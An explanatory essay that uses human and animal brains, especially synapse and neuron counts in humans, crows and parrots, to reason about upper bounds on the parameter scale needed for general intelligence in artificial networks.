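# Brains and animal minds as evidence about the minimal scale of general intelligence

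## The question and what a living brain can prove

The minimal scale of general intelligence is the smallest size and least experience with which some possible system could learn and solve new problems across many unrelated domains. Nobody knows what that scale is. Researchers who want to estimate it for artificial neural networks often start from brains, because general intelligence already exists in brains, which range from the 302 nerve cells of one much-studied worm to the roughly 100 billion of a human. Stein-Perlman's *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* calls biology the only possible source of reasonable bounds.

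### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical and chemical signals. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing power would match the human brain describes the usual sequence. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, which raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse, or spike, down a fibre called the axon. At a synapse, where the axon meets another neuron, the spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage in the receiving cell. The size of this effect is the strength, or weight, of the synapse, and it changes with the past activity of both cells. Such changes are a large part of how brains learn. A human brain has somewhere between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses.

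An artificial neural network is a program that loosely imitates this arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that layers of simple nodes pass numbers to one another, and each connection between nodes has a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next answer slightly better. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Some large models use only their most relevant parameters for each piece of input, so they have fewer active parameters than total parameters.

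A language model reads text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model might split into "un", "believe" and "able". A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. For the largest runs, it probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

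People compare synapses with parameters because each is adjustable and sets how strongly one unit influences another. The comparison is loose because neurons also signal through chemicals that diffuse widely and through direct electrical junctions, and some of the brain's other cells may also help process information.

### Intelligence as a matter of degree

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve new problems across many unrelated domains, and a creature or a machine can have more or less of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected older definitions in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), among them "the ability of an organism to solve new problems", and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their mathematical version combines an agent's scores in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more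 weight on the simpler ones. The resulting scale runs from the simplest reactive agents to universally optimal ones (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011), but nobody can apply it directly to a real agent.

Other scales put a human at the top. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as 100% and scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities, from reading to working memory. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, though both models are now well behind the frontier. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a ladder that runs from mastery of a single game to the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Scales like these suit software better than animals. A crow would score zero on reading and calculus, and its total wouldn't show what it can do with unfamiliar problems. The open-ended definition avoids this. It also lets us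 ask which new problems a crow solves, and how different they are from one another, without having to decide whether it is generally intelligent.

### From a brain to an upper bound

The argument that leads from a brain to a network has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain with S synapses has ability A.
2. For some number k, a network with k × S parameters can do whatever those S synapses do.
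3. Therefore some network with k × S parameters could have ability A.

N(A) is the smallest number of parameters with which any possible system can have ability A. The conclusion is that N(A) ≤ kS, which puts an upper bound on this minimum.

We can observe whether the brain has the ability, so most of the uncertainty is in k, the number of parameters per synapse. Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives a range of 2 trillion to 20 quadrillion parameters for a network that would suffice for any task a human brain can do within a second. With 100 trillion synapses in the brain, that is 0.02 to 200 parameters per synapse. Overestimating k only loosens the bound, but underestimating it makes the bound invalid.

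The number k need not express any deep equivalence between the two kinds of system. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge and whose only example of a bridge is made of steel. With some engineering, that person could show that 100,000 bricks are enough without settling how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel, which has no clear answer.

The argument gives no lower bound on N(A). Showing that N(A) is at least some number L would require ruling out every possible system smaller than L, including those nobody has built, and a single working example cannot do that. The human brain therefore shows that a certain scale is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. It is easy but wrong to infer from "a brain with 100 trillion synapses is intelligent" that "an intelligent network needs 100 trillion parameters."

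A flying bird that weighs 10 grams proves that 10 grams of matter can fly under its own power, but it doesn't show whether 5 grams could. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system…*, built a machine that weighs 984 milligrams with its battery, less than a tenth of the bird's weight, and stays in the air for more than four minutes. This lowers the upper limit on the minimum weight needed for sustained flight, but not for living as a bird, which also requires finding food and the way home. A reported weight may also leave out equipment needed for flight. The 21-milligram flyer from the University of California, Berkeley, described in heise online's *World's smallest untethered flying robot is just under one centimeter tall* (2025), works only inside a strong external magnetic field that drives and steers it, and the 21 milligrams don't include the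 apparatus that produces the field.

The word "could" in the conclusion means only that suitable parameter values exist, not that we know how to find them. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Even the worm with 302 neurons has been hard to simulate. Biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

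People disagree about how far this bound exceeds the computation that general intelligence needs. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), accepts the brain's own computation as an upper bound and describes two views. Some people expect engineered systems to become far more efficient than brains, since evolution barely selected for good programmers or inventors. Others expect engineers to lag far behind for a long time, since evolution finely tuned the brain's machinery. Byrnes doubts both, and guesses that the brain spends perhaps half its computation on things like smell that a thinking machine could drop. Byrnes is more uncertain about whether silicon suits the brain's algorithms better or worse than living cells do. A commenter under *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (2025), a forum post about small brain-inspired networks, gives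 another reason to think that general intelligence could need less computation than the brain uses. Human reasoning evolved quickly, perhaps mostly through the enlargement of a chimpanzee-like brain, so evolution has had little time to make it more efficient. That seems plausible, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much less computation would be enough.

### Why small brains matter

Every working example sets an upper bound on the scale a task requires, so the smallest examples are the most informative. If humans can already solve a puzzle, an elephant that solves it adds little. But a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, about a hundred-thousandth of the human number, so a bee that solves the puzzle lowers the bound for it by the same factor.

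A small brain that solves a puzzle lowers the upper bound on size for that puzzle only. A bee that learns to tell two patterns apart is not evidence that a network with a billion parameters can hold a conversation. Bounds for separate abilities can be combined up to a point. Two networks with different abilities, plus a component that sends each problem to the right one, have both abilities at roughly the sum of their sizes. General intelligence is hard to bound this way because it includes coping with problems that nobody listed in advance.

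It is easy to make the same mistake with small artificial networks. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* emphasized the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of 27 million parameters that did very well on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, after training on about 1,000 examples. Commenters replied that the best Go-playing networks may be about as small and can only play Go, and that 27 million parameters leave very little room for knowledge of the world. They were right that the two claims are separate, because the result lowers the bound on the network size needed for a family of puzzles, but not for general intelligence.

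### What would support a lower bound

A lower bound needs evidence about what smaller systems cannot do. One kind would be an ability that declines steadily as brains get smaller, across many species with senses, bodies and upbringing as similar as possible. That would suggest that brain size limits the ability, and one could extrapolate to the size at which the ability disappears. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a crude version of this evidence, with only two data points. Another commenter in the same discussion drew the natural conclusion that a brain of chimpanzee scale, with that architecture, is not enough for human reasoning.

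The qualification about architecture matters most. Bees don't play chess, but Byrnes, following up a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters, a twentieth of the bee's synapse count, can play it better than any human. Even a careful survey of insects would have put the minimum size for chess much too high. A steady decline across species can show what brains with a certain architecture need when they develop in a certain way. Extending that result to all possible networks would require a reason to think that no other architecture does better. Christiano has suggested that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources, which would put brain size near the true minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith reports the idea without investigating it.

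Arguments from storage are firmer. A parameter with b bits of precision can take 2ᵇ values, so P parameters can hold at most b × P bits. If an ability requires K bits of knowledge that no encoding can shorten, P must be at least K/b, whatever the architecture. Byrnes uses this kind of reasoning against Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a computer chip from 1982. The chip can address 16 megabytes of memory, and Byrnes suspects that 16 megabytes of knowledge is not enough.

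The inequality holds, but nobody knows K. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At 16 bits per parameter, these amounts would fill 5 billion and 50 billion parameters. Both are generous guesses at how much one person may store. The knowledge a general learner needs may be far smaller, since a person can solve new problems without having memorised large amounts of text.

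Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a predictor able to master every sequence of symbols of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n itself, even with unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor masters a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. For any predictor, we can construct a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to flip each answer, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, which gets every symbol wrong. A predictor much less complex than n therefore fails on at least one sequence of complexity up to n.

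The theorem sets a real lower bound on the size of the program a learner starts with, but not on the size of a trained network. It applies only to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to n, including sequences contrived to defeat them, and no animal has to meet that standard. More important, Legg's n measures the program before it sees any data and does not count the memory it fills afterwards.

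### Size, lifetime data and inheritance

Discussions of scale often conflate three quantities. Size is the number of adjustable connections. Lifetime data is what the individual sees, hears and does. Inherited experience is what a learner starts with, which evolution built into the genome, and through it into the newborn brain, before its first sensation.

A human adult is proof that about as many connections as a brain has can produce general intelligence if they are set the right way, however they came to be set. A human childhood is weaker evidence about how much data is needed, because it is enough for a learner that starts with a human inheritance but may or may not be enough for a network that starts with random parameters. If any starting point is allowed, the minimum is zero, because a system could happen to start with the right parameters.

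Stein-Perlman gives biological bounds on training and the assumptions behind them. Training a human-level system takes at least the inputs of one human upbringing, if artificial learning algorithms are less efficient than the human one. It takes at most the inputs of human evolution, if engineers can search at least as well as evolution did and evolution was not lucky. The genome limits the complexity of the learning algorithm humans are born with, but Stein-Perlman concedes that this tells us almost nothing about how hard such an algorithm is to find. The lower bound is the shakiest, because a learning algorithm more efficient than the human one would remove it.

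The particular mixture found in humans also reflects constraints specific to animals. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), points out that a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, while a childhood ten times longer would give predators and accidents ten times as long to kill the child. Evolution could add instincts with almost no extra resources, since it was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations. Engineers can buy more parameters and more text, and training a network for longer doesn't expose it to predators.

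## Counting the neurons and synapses of the human brain

The upper bound k × S can be no more accurate than the estimate of S, the number of synapses. Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. The published totals, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, are all extrapolated from very small samples or from averages reported by others. Neurons are easier to count, although the best-known figure comes from only four brains.

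### Neurons

For decades textbooks put the number of neurons at 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists. Most thought the number was settled, but none could name an original source for it.

Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent had by then invented a faster way to count, the isotropic fractionator. *The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes the procedure. A technician hardens the brain in a fixative for at least two weeks, cuts it up and grinds the pieces in detergent. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but not their nuclei, leaving a liquid full of loose nuclei. A dye makes every nucleus glow blue under ultraviolet light. The technician shakes the liquid until it is uniform, counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and multiplies their density by the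 total volume. To find what share of the nuclei belong to neurons, the technician then uses an antibody that marks nuclei containing NeuN, a protein found in most neurons and in no other brain cells.

Dissolving the tissue evens out the large differences in neuron density between regions. The method assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus. It also misses the few kinds of neuron that lack NeuN, but these are too rare to change the total much.

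Azevedo and colleagues used the method in 2009 on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. They found an average of 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Another 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement. The rest of the brain had fewer than a billion. The cortex, with the white matter beneath it, made up 82% of the brain's mass but had only 19% of its neurons.

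Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that four men's brains are too few to support a figure as exact as 86 billion. The counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 73 to 99 billion. Goriely could find only one other whole-brain count by this method, from Lent's group. It covered five women aged 71 to 84, who averaged 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, so the two intervals barely touch. Scaling the women's average up to the weight of the men's heavier brains would raise it to 79 billion, but the two lightest of the women's brains had the most neurons, so there is little reason to scale by weight.

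Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure, citing the difficulty of working with postmortem human brains, but recommends using such estimates cautiously. Goriely seems to be right about the statistics.

Stereology, an older family of methods, gives higher numbers. It estimates the contents of a solid object from a random sample of thin slices. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reviews a study of 94 Danish adults that found about 19 billion neurons in the neocortex (the bulk of the human cerebral cortex) in women and 23 billion in men. A study of 19 men found 109 billion granule cells, the small neurons that fill the cerebellum, compared with the fractionator's 69 billion cerebellar neurons of all kinds. The stereological figures imply a total of about 130 billion neurons in a brain.

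The plausible range is therefore roughly 60 to 130 billion neurons. Part of this range reflects real differences between people. The 94 normal Danes had between 14.7 and 32 billion neocortical neurons. The person with 14.7 billion provides the tightest upper bound on the number general intelligence requires, but some of the spread must be measurement error, so that person's true count may be higher.

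### Synapses in the neocortex

Synapses are too small and crowded to count with an ordinary microscope. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) made the most careful estimate in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, using stereology and electron microscopy on the brains of five young men. They measured the volume of the neocortex by laying a grid of points over slices of one hemisphere and counting the points that fell on cortex. They then took two small blocks of tissue at random from each of the four lobes, cut them into sections less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, and photographed neighbouring sections.

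Counting synapses in a single section would overrepresent large ones, because a section is more likely to cut through a large synapse than a small one. Tang and colleagues therefore used the disector method, which counts a synapse only if it appears in one section and not in the next. Each synapse ends only once in a given direction, whatever its size, so large and small synapses are equally likely to be counted.

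After a correction for the shrinkage of the tissue, the density was about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The average neocortex had a volume of 590 cubic centimetres, which gives

280 million per mm³ × 590,000 mm³ ≈ 165 trillion synapses.

Estimates for the five brains ranged from 130 to 193 trillion synapses. The sampling was careful, but the team counted an average of only 288 synapses per brain, so each one represents more than half a trillion others.

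An earlier paper from the same group, *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), gives 164 trillion, also for five young men. It includes a check on whether synapses disappear between death and preservation. In a dog, a cow and three pigs, a two-day delay lowered synapse density by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. Pakkenberg, an author of the 2003 study, also led *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), which gives a total of about 150 trillion. The figures in all three papers probably come from the same five brains, so they would not be independent confirmations.

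Electron microscopists can now also map every synapse in a small block of tissue, because software does most of the work. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* estimates that finding synapses by hand takes about 0.1 hours per cubic micrometre, or 100 million hours for a cubic millimetre. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with some 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* later described a mouse dataset of similar size.

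If the whole neocortex had the same synapse density as the human fragment, it would have about 90 trillion synapses, a little over half of the stereological estimate. The fragment came from the temporal lobe of one person. Tang and colleagues found densities from 160 to 360 million synapses per cubic millimetre in that lobe, so the fragment's density is just below the lowest they found in any brain. The two results are compatible, but the fragment gives no reason to raise the estimate.

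### From the neocortex to the whole brain

A total for the whole brain must include the synapses outside the neocortex, which nobody has measured well. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex and scales up in two ways. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, and if it has the same share of the synapses, the total is about 1.3 times the neocortical figure, or 180 trillion. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, and if its share of the synapses matches that instead, the total is about 2.3 times the neocortical figure, or 320 trillion.

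Most of the larger totals come from applying an average to the wrong tissue. The table shows the arithmetic, including a calculation based on a density in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*.

| Total | Region | Calculation | Where the starting figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 trillion | Neocortex | 150 million per mm³ × 590 cm³ | The human fragment mapped in 2024 |
| 165 trillion | Neocortex | 280 million per mm³ × 590 cm³ | Tang and colleagues |
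| 180–320 trillion | Whole brain | 140 trillion × 1.3 to 2.3 | AI Impacts |
| 590 trillion | Neocortex | 1 billion per mm³ × 590 cm³ | A 2005 article quoted by BioNumbers |
| 700 trillion | Whole brain | 7,000 per neuron × 100 billion neurons | Wikipedia in 2015, quoted by AI Impacts |
| 1,000 trillion | Whole brain | 10,000 per neuron × 100 billion neurons | A round number |

AI Impacts traced the 700 trillion figure to a mistake. Tang and colleagues had divided their synapse total by the number of neocortical neurons to get 6,940 synapses per neuron. Wikipedia then applied the rounded figure of 7,000 to all 100 billion neurons in the brain, most of which are cerebellar granule cells with only a handful of synapses each. The 590 trillion figure relies on a density that is inconsistent with the total in the same source. The 2005 article gives the cortex 150 trillion synapses, "or about a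 trillion synapses per cubic centimeter", but at that density they would fit into 150 cubic centimetres, about a quarter of the neocortex's actual volume.

A factor of two can also cause confusion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the product because each synapse belongs to two neurons. This is correct if the average includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes. But the average of 6,940 synapses per neuron is the total number of synapses divided by the number of neurons, so halving the product would leave out half of the synapses.

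Adding up synapses by cell type also suggests that the low end of AI Impacts' range is closer to the truth. The cerebellum's 69 billion granule cells, at five synapses each, have about a third of a trillion. Its 28 million Purkinje cells, which are large output neurons, have up to 200,000 each, or at most 5.6 trillion in total. There are less than a billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, and even at 10,000 synapses each they would add at most 10 trillion. With 165 trillion in the neocortex, the total is about 180 trillion. For the total to reach 320 trillion, the neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum would need about 150,000 synapses each, nearly as many as a Purkinje cell. This estimate is crude and omits several minor cell types, but those cells would need an extraordinary number of synapses each to change the total substantially.

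The familiar figure of 100 trillion synapses, which Scientific American still uses, is therefore roughly the right order of magnitude. The quadrillion in Aberlin's *Special Delivery* is probably several times too high. As with k, overestimating S only loosens the upper bound. The error matters more when comparing the size of an artificial network to that of a brain, because it makes the network look several times smaller relative to the brain than it is.

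### No fixed number per neuron

Neurons are much easier to count than synapses, but a neuron count alone doesn't give a reliable synapse count because the number of synapses per neuron varies considerably. Even within the human neocortex, Tang and colleagues found averages from about 4,400 per neuron in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, to 7,500 in the temporal lobe.

Differences between species are at least as large. The University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more* describes a 2021 comparison of macaques and mice by Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct 107 macaque neurons and 81 mouse neurons from the same layers of the primary visual cortex, where the cells have similar shapes in both animals. They identified nearly 6,000 synapses in the macaque tissue and more than 9,700 in the mouse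 tissue. The mouse neurons received two to five times as many connections as the macaque neurons, both excitatory and inhibitory.

The team suspected that energy was the reason, and trained artificial networks under a penalty for sending signals and maintaining connections. As the networks gained neurons, their connections became sparser. This shows that pressure to save energy could produce the pattern, but not that it did so in evolution.

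If the difference in synapses per neuron holds beyond the visual cortex, an average from mouse cortex would overstate the number of synapses in a primate's cortex several times over. The comparison covers one part of the cortex in two species, so it can't be used to correct estimates for humans. But it means that the ratio of neurons between two species is only a rough guide to the ratio of their synapses. It is also evidence against the idea that an animal is cleverer because each of its neurons has more connections.

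### Overproduction and pruning in childhood

The number of synapses also changes with age. Young brains form extra synapses and later eliminate many of them, a process called pruning. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* reports that density is already in the adult range in newborns, peaks at age one to two at about 50% above the adult average, and falls between ages two and sixteen.

This matters for the bound because a child does much of its learning with the larger network. The adult number of synapses is enough to have an ability, but a system that has to acquire the ability in the human way might need the peak number. A child's brain reaches about 80% of its adult weight within two or three years, according to Walløe and colleagues. If cortical volume keeps pace and the frontal lobe is typical, the peak is only about 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the adult number, or roughly 200 trillion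 synapses in the neocortex. The claim that a three-year-old has a quadrillion synapses, which AI Impacts found on Wikipedia, would require a much larger surplus.

A two-year-old has more synapses per cubic millimetre than an adult but can solve far fewer problems. Problem-solving ability evidently depends on which connections remain and how strong they are, as well as on how many there are.

### From synapses to operations per second

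The number of synapses also feeds into estimates of how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith's 2020 report reached its central range by a multiplication:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse.

Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 operations to reproduce a spike's effect at a synapse. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* quotes a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶, which falls within Carlsmith's.

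Other methods served mainly as checks. One takes an artificial system that does roughly the job of a piece of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales its computation up to the whole organ. Carlsmith gave this less weight, partly because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. Another uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. A third method, based on how fast the brain can move information, produced no estimate that Carlsmith was willing to rely on. Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough for the task, and put the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

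Uncertainty about the number of synapses accounts for only a factor of ten in the ten-thousandfold central range. Using AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would narrow that range to between about 2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what a synapse does when a spike arrives, which better counting cannot resolve.

### Which part of the total matters

About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum. Whether to count them in an estimate of the scale of intelligence depends on what the cerebellum contributes to thinking, which is not well understood. The total number of neurons can be misleading on its own. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. Still, there is reason not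 to dismiss the cerebellum altogether. Across the mammals that Herculano-Houzel had measured by 2009, the number of neurons in the cerebellum rose in step with the number in the cortex, which suggests that the two are related.

Leaving out the cerebellum cuts the number of neurons by a factor of five, but on the rough sum above it removes only about 3% of the synapses. Synapses are the closer counterpart of parameters, so S hardly depends on what the cerebellum does.

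Dividing up the neocortex is harder. Tang and colleagues found about 59 trillion synapses in the frontal lobe, which is important for planning, and 22 trillion in the occipital lobe, which mostly handles vision. A thinking machine that didn't need to see could perhaps do without the occipital lobe's synapses, which would lower the neocortical total by 13%. Nobody has shown that the frontal lobe could reason on its own, because in every person studied it developed alongside the rest of the brain and receives most of its information from other regions. Until someone shows which regions are dispensable, the safe value of S is the whole-brain total, about 180 trillion on the best available measurements.

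## Neuron counts in birds and other animals

Crows and parrots look like strong candidates for lowering the upper bound that the human brain sets on the minimal scale of general intelligence, since some of them match chimpanzees in tests of reasoning and planning. Their brains weigh at most 25 grams, compared with about 450 grams for a chimpanzee's. But a crow's brain has many more neurons per gram, so its weight greatly understates the size of its network.

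### Why brain weight misleads

Larger brains usually have more neurons, but the neurons themselves also tend to be larger, and how much larger depends on the group of animals. Biologists describe the relationship with a power law:

M = aNᵇ

The mass M of the cerebral cortex is related to its number of neurons N by M = aN^b, where a and b are constants for a group of species. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives b as about 1.09 for primates and 1.58 for other mammals. If one primate has ten times as many cortical neurons as another, its cortex weighs about 12 times as much, while in other mammals it weighs about 38 times as much. The two formulas diverge as brains get larger. For a cortex of about two kilograms, the primate formula predicts 36 billion neurons and the formula for other mammals predicts 3.4 billion.

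In songbirds and parrots, the exponent is close to 1, according to *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022). These birds' neurons therefore hardly grow as the number of neurons increases. Herculano-Houzel's explanation, in Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), is that most of a bird's neurons stay small and connect only to nearby cells, while a small percentage grow large enough to make longer connections.

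Comparisons with reptiles are more extreme. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) combined counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, half as many as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird. In the paper's best-fitting model, reptiles have the fewest neurons for a given brain mass, and most birds and mammals have more. Monkeys and apes have the most, along with a group of birds that includes songbirds, parrots, owls and hawks.

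### Counts in 28 bird species

*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports the first systematic count of neurons in birds, covering 28 species from the zebra finch to the emu. The researchers counted neurons in separate regions of each brain using the isotropic fractionator, the method that produced the figure of 86 billion neurons for humans. Parrots and songbirds had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and two to four times as many as comparable rodents.

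Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cerebral cortex in mammals. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, give shares of 62% for parrots, 78% for songbirds and 19% for primates. The songbird figure looks too high. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the counts by Olkowicz and colleagues and gives 1.6 pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron for parrots, 0.98 for songbirds and 0.26 for mammals. At a ratio of 0.98, the pallium can have at most half of the brain's neurons, which is still more than twice the mammalian share.

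The table's bird counts come from Güntürkün and colleagues, Ströckens and colleagues and Vanderbilt University, and its mammal counts come mostly from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The neuron densities for the raven and the macaw are based on a brain mass of 25 grams, the top of the range for crows and parrots, so their true densities are probably higher.

| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Pallial neurons (billions) | Pallial neurons per gram of brain (millions) |
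|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 8–10 | 0.8 | 80–100 |
| Raven | At most 25 | 1.2 | At least 48 |
| Macaw | At most 25 | More than 1.7 | More than 68 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7.4 | 13–16 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | 11 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

A rook, a bird in the crow family, has about half as many pallial neurons as a macaque, in a brain with a tenth of the mass. Its brain weighs the same as that of a marmoset, a small monkey, but has three times as many pallial neurons.

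So many neurons would need a lot of energy if each used as much as a mammal's. Güntürkün and colleagues report that a pigeon's neurons use only about a third as much. The neurons could be more efficient, or they could do less, for example because they have fewer synapses. Fewer synapses would make the bird's brain a smaller network than its neuron count suggests, but greater efficiency would not.

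### Neurons in the associative areas

Some pallial neurons mainly process what the animal sees and hears. Ströckens and colleagues suspected that flexible behaviour depends more on the associative areas, which link sensory input to movement. In birds, these areas are the mesopallium and nidopallium. The team compared three kinds of crow (carrion crows, hooded crows and rooks) with pigeons, chickens and ostriches, using four birds of each species. The ostrich was the critical case because it has the largest brain of any living bird but is not known for being clever.

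The team sliced one hemisphere of each brain, separated six regions under a microscope and counted the neurons in each with the isotropic fractionator. Birds' red blood cells have nuclei, unlike those of mammals, so the team had to recognise these nuclei by their elongated shape and leave them out of the count.

The ostrich's pallium weighed more than three times as much as a crow's but had only 208 million neurons per hemisphere, compared with averages of 302 to 409 million in the three crow species. The crows' extra neurons were all in the associative areas, where they had 238 to 330 million and the ostrich had 124 million. Crows and ostriches had similar numbers in the hyperpallium, which is mostly visual.

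Ströckens and colleagues compare these figures with neuron counts for the prefrontal cortex, an associative region at the front of a mammal's brain. It has about 68 million neurons per hemisphere in a rhesus macaque, 115 million in a baboon and, they predict, just under 300 million in a chimpanzee. By this measure, a crow is roughly level with a chimpanzee. Güntürkün and colleagues concede that the comparison favors the crow, because mammals also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

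The behavioural evidence is weaker than the neuron counts. Nobody had tested ostriches in cognitive experiments, so Ströckens and colleagues relied on a collection of 2,608 reports covering 1,018 bird species. None of the reports described an ostrich doing something new. The three crow species are also close relatives, so they aren't three independent tests of the idea.

Güntürkün and colleagues propose that clever birds and apes share four brain features. Both have a large number of associative neurons, and an area that does the work of the prefrontal cortex, such as making decisions. Their associative areas receive a dense supply of fibres that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. They also have groups of neurons that hold information in working memory through flexible patterns of activity. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago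 and probably evolved these features separately. Güntürkün and colleagues think this suggests that the features are hard to replace.

This is reasonable evidence about brains, but it doesn't show that an artificial network needs the same features. Even among animals, the argument requires evidence that less clever species lack these features or have less of them. Güntürkün and colleagues raise this problem themselves about the brain's large-scale wiring. A pigeon's pallium is wired much like a mammal's, but many species share the main properties of that wiring, whatever their abilities.

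### Does the number of pallial neurons predict intelligence?

Among birds, neuron counts predict cognition fairly well. Güntürkün and colleagues cite a comparison of 111 bird species in which the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of complex cognition. The comparison measured cognition by counting published reports of wild birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways. This measure is crude, but it allows comparisons between species that nobody has tested in a laboratory. Brain size alone is a worse predictor. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* finds no correlation between birds' rate of innovation and absolute brain size, because heavy birds such as ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains and poor cognitive skills.

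The prediction is less successful when birds and mammals are ranked together. A raven has about a sixth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee, and fewer than a macaque, yet Güntürkün and colleagues consider crows and parrots the equals of great apes. Humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans, a small ratio for such a large difference in ability.

*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons to doubt that neuron counts are a good guide to intelligence. Neuron numbers rise with body mass in both birds and mammals, so a high count may reflect a large body rather than unusual intelligence. Some small-brained fish also have cognitive abilities comparable to those of primates. The paper disputes Herculano-Houzel's 2023 proposal that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features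 with monkeys and apes, which was based on neuron numbers estimated from the cavity in its skull.

Elephants are a problem for using the total number of neurons to estimate intelligence, because their cerebellum has so many, perhaps to control the trunk. An African elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number and slightly fewer than a chimpanzee has. This count seems to match the elephant's abilities much better than the total does.

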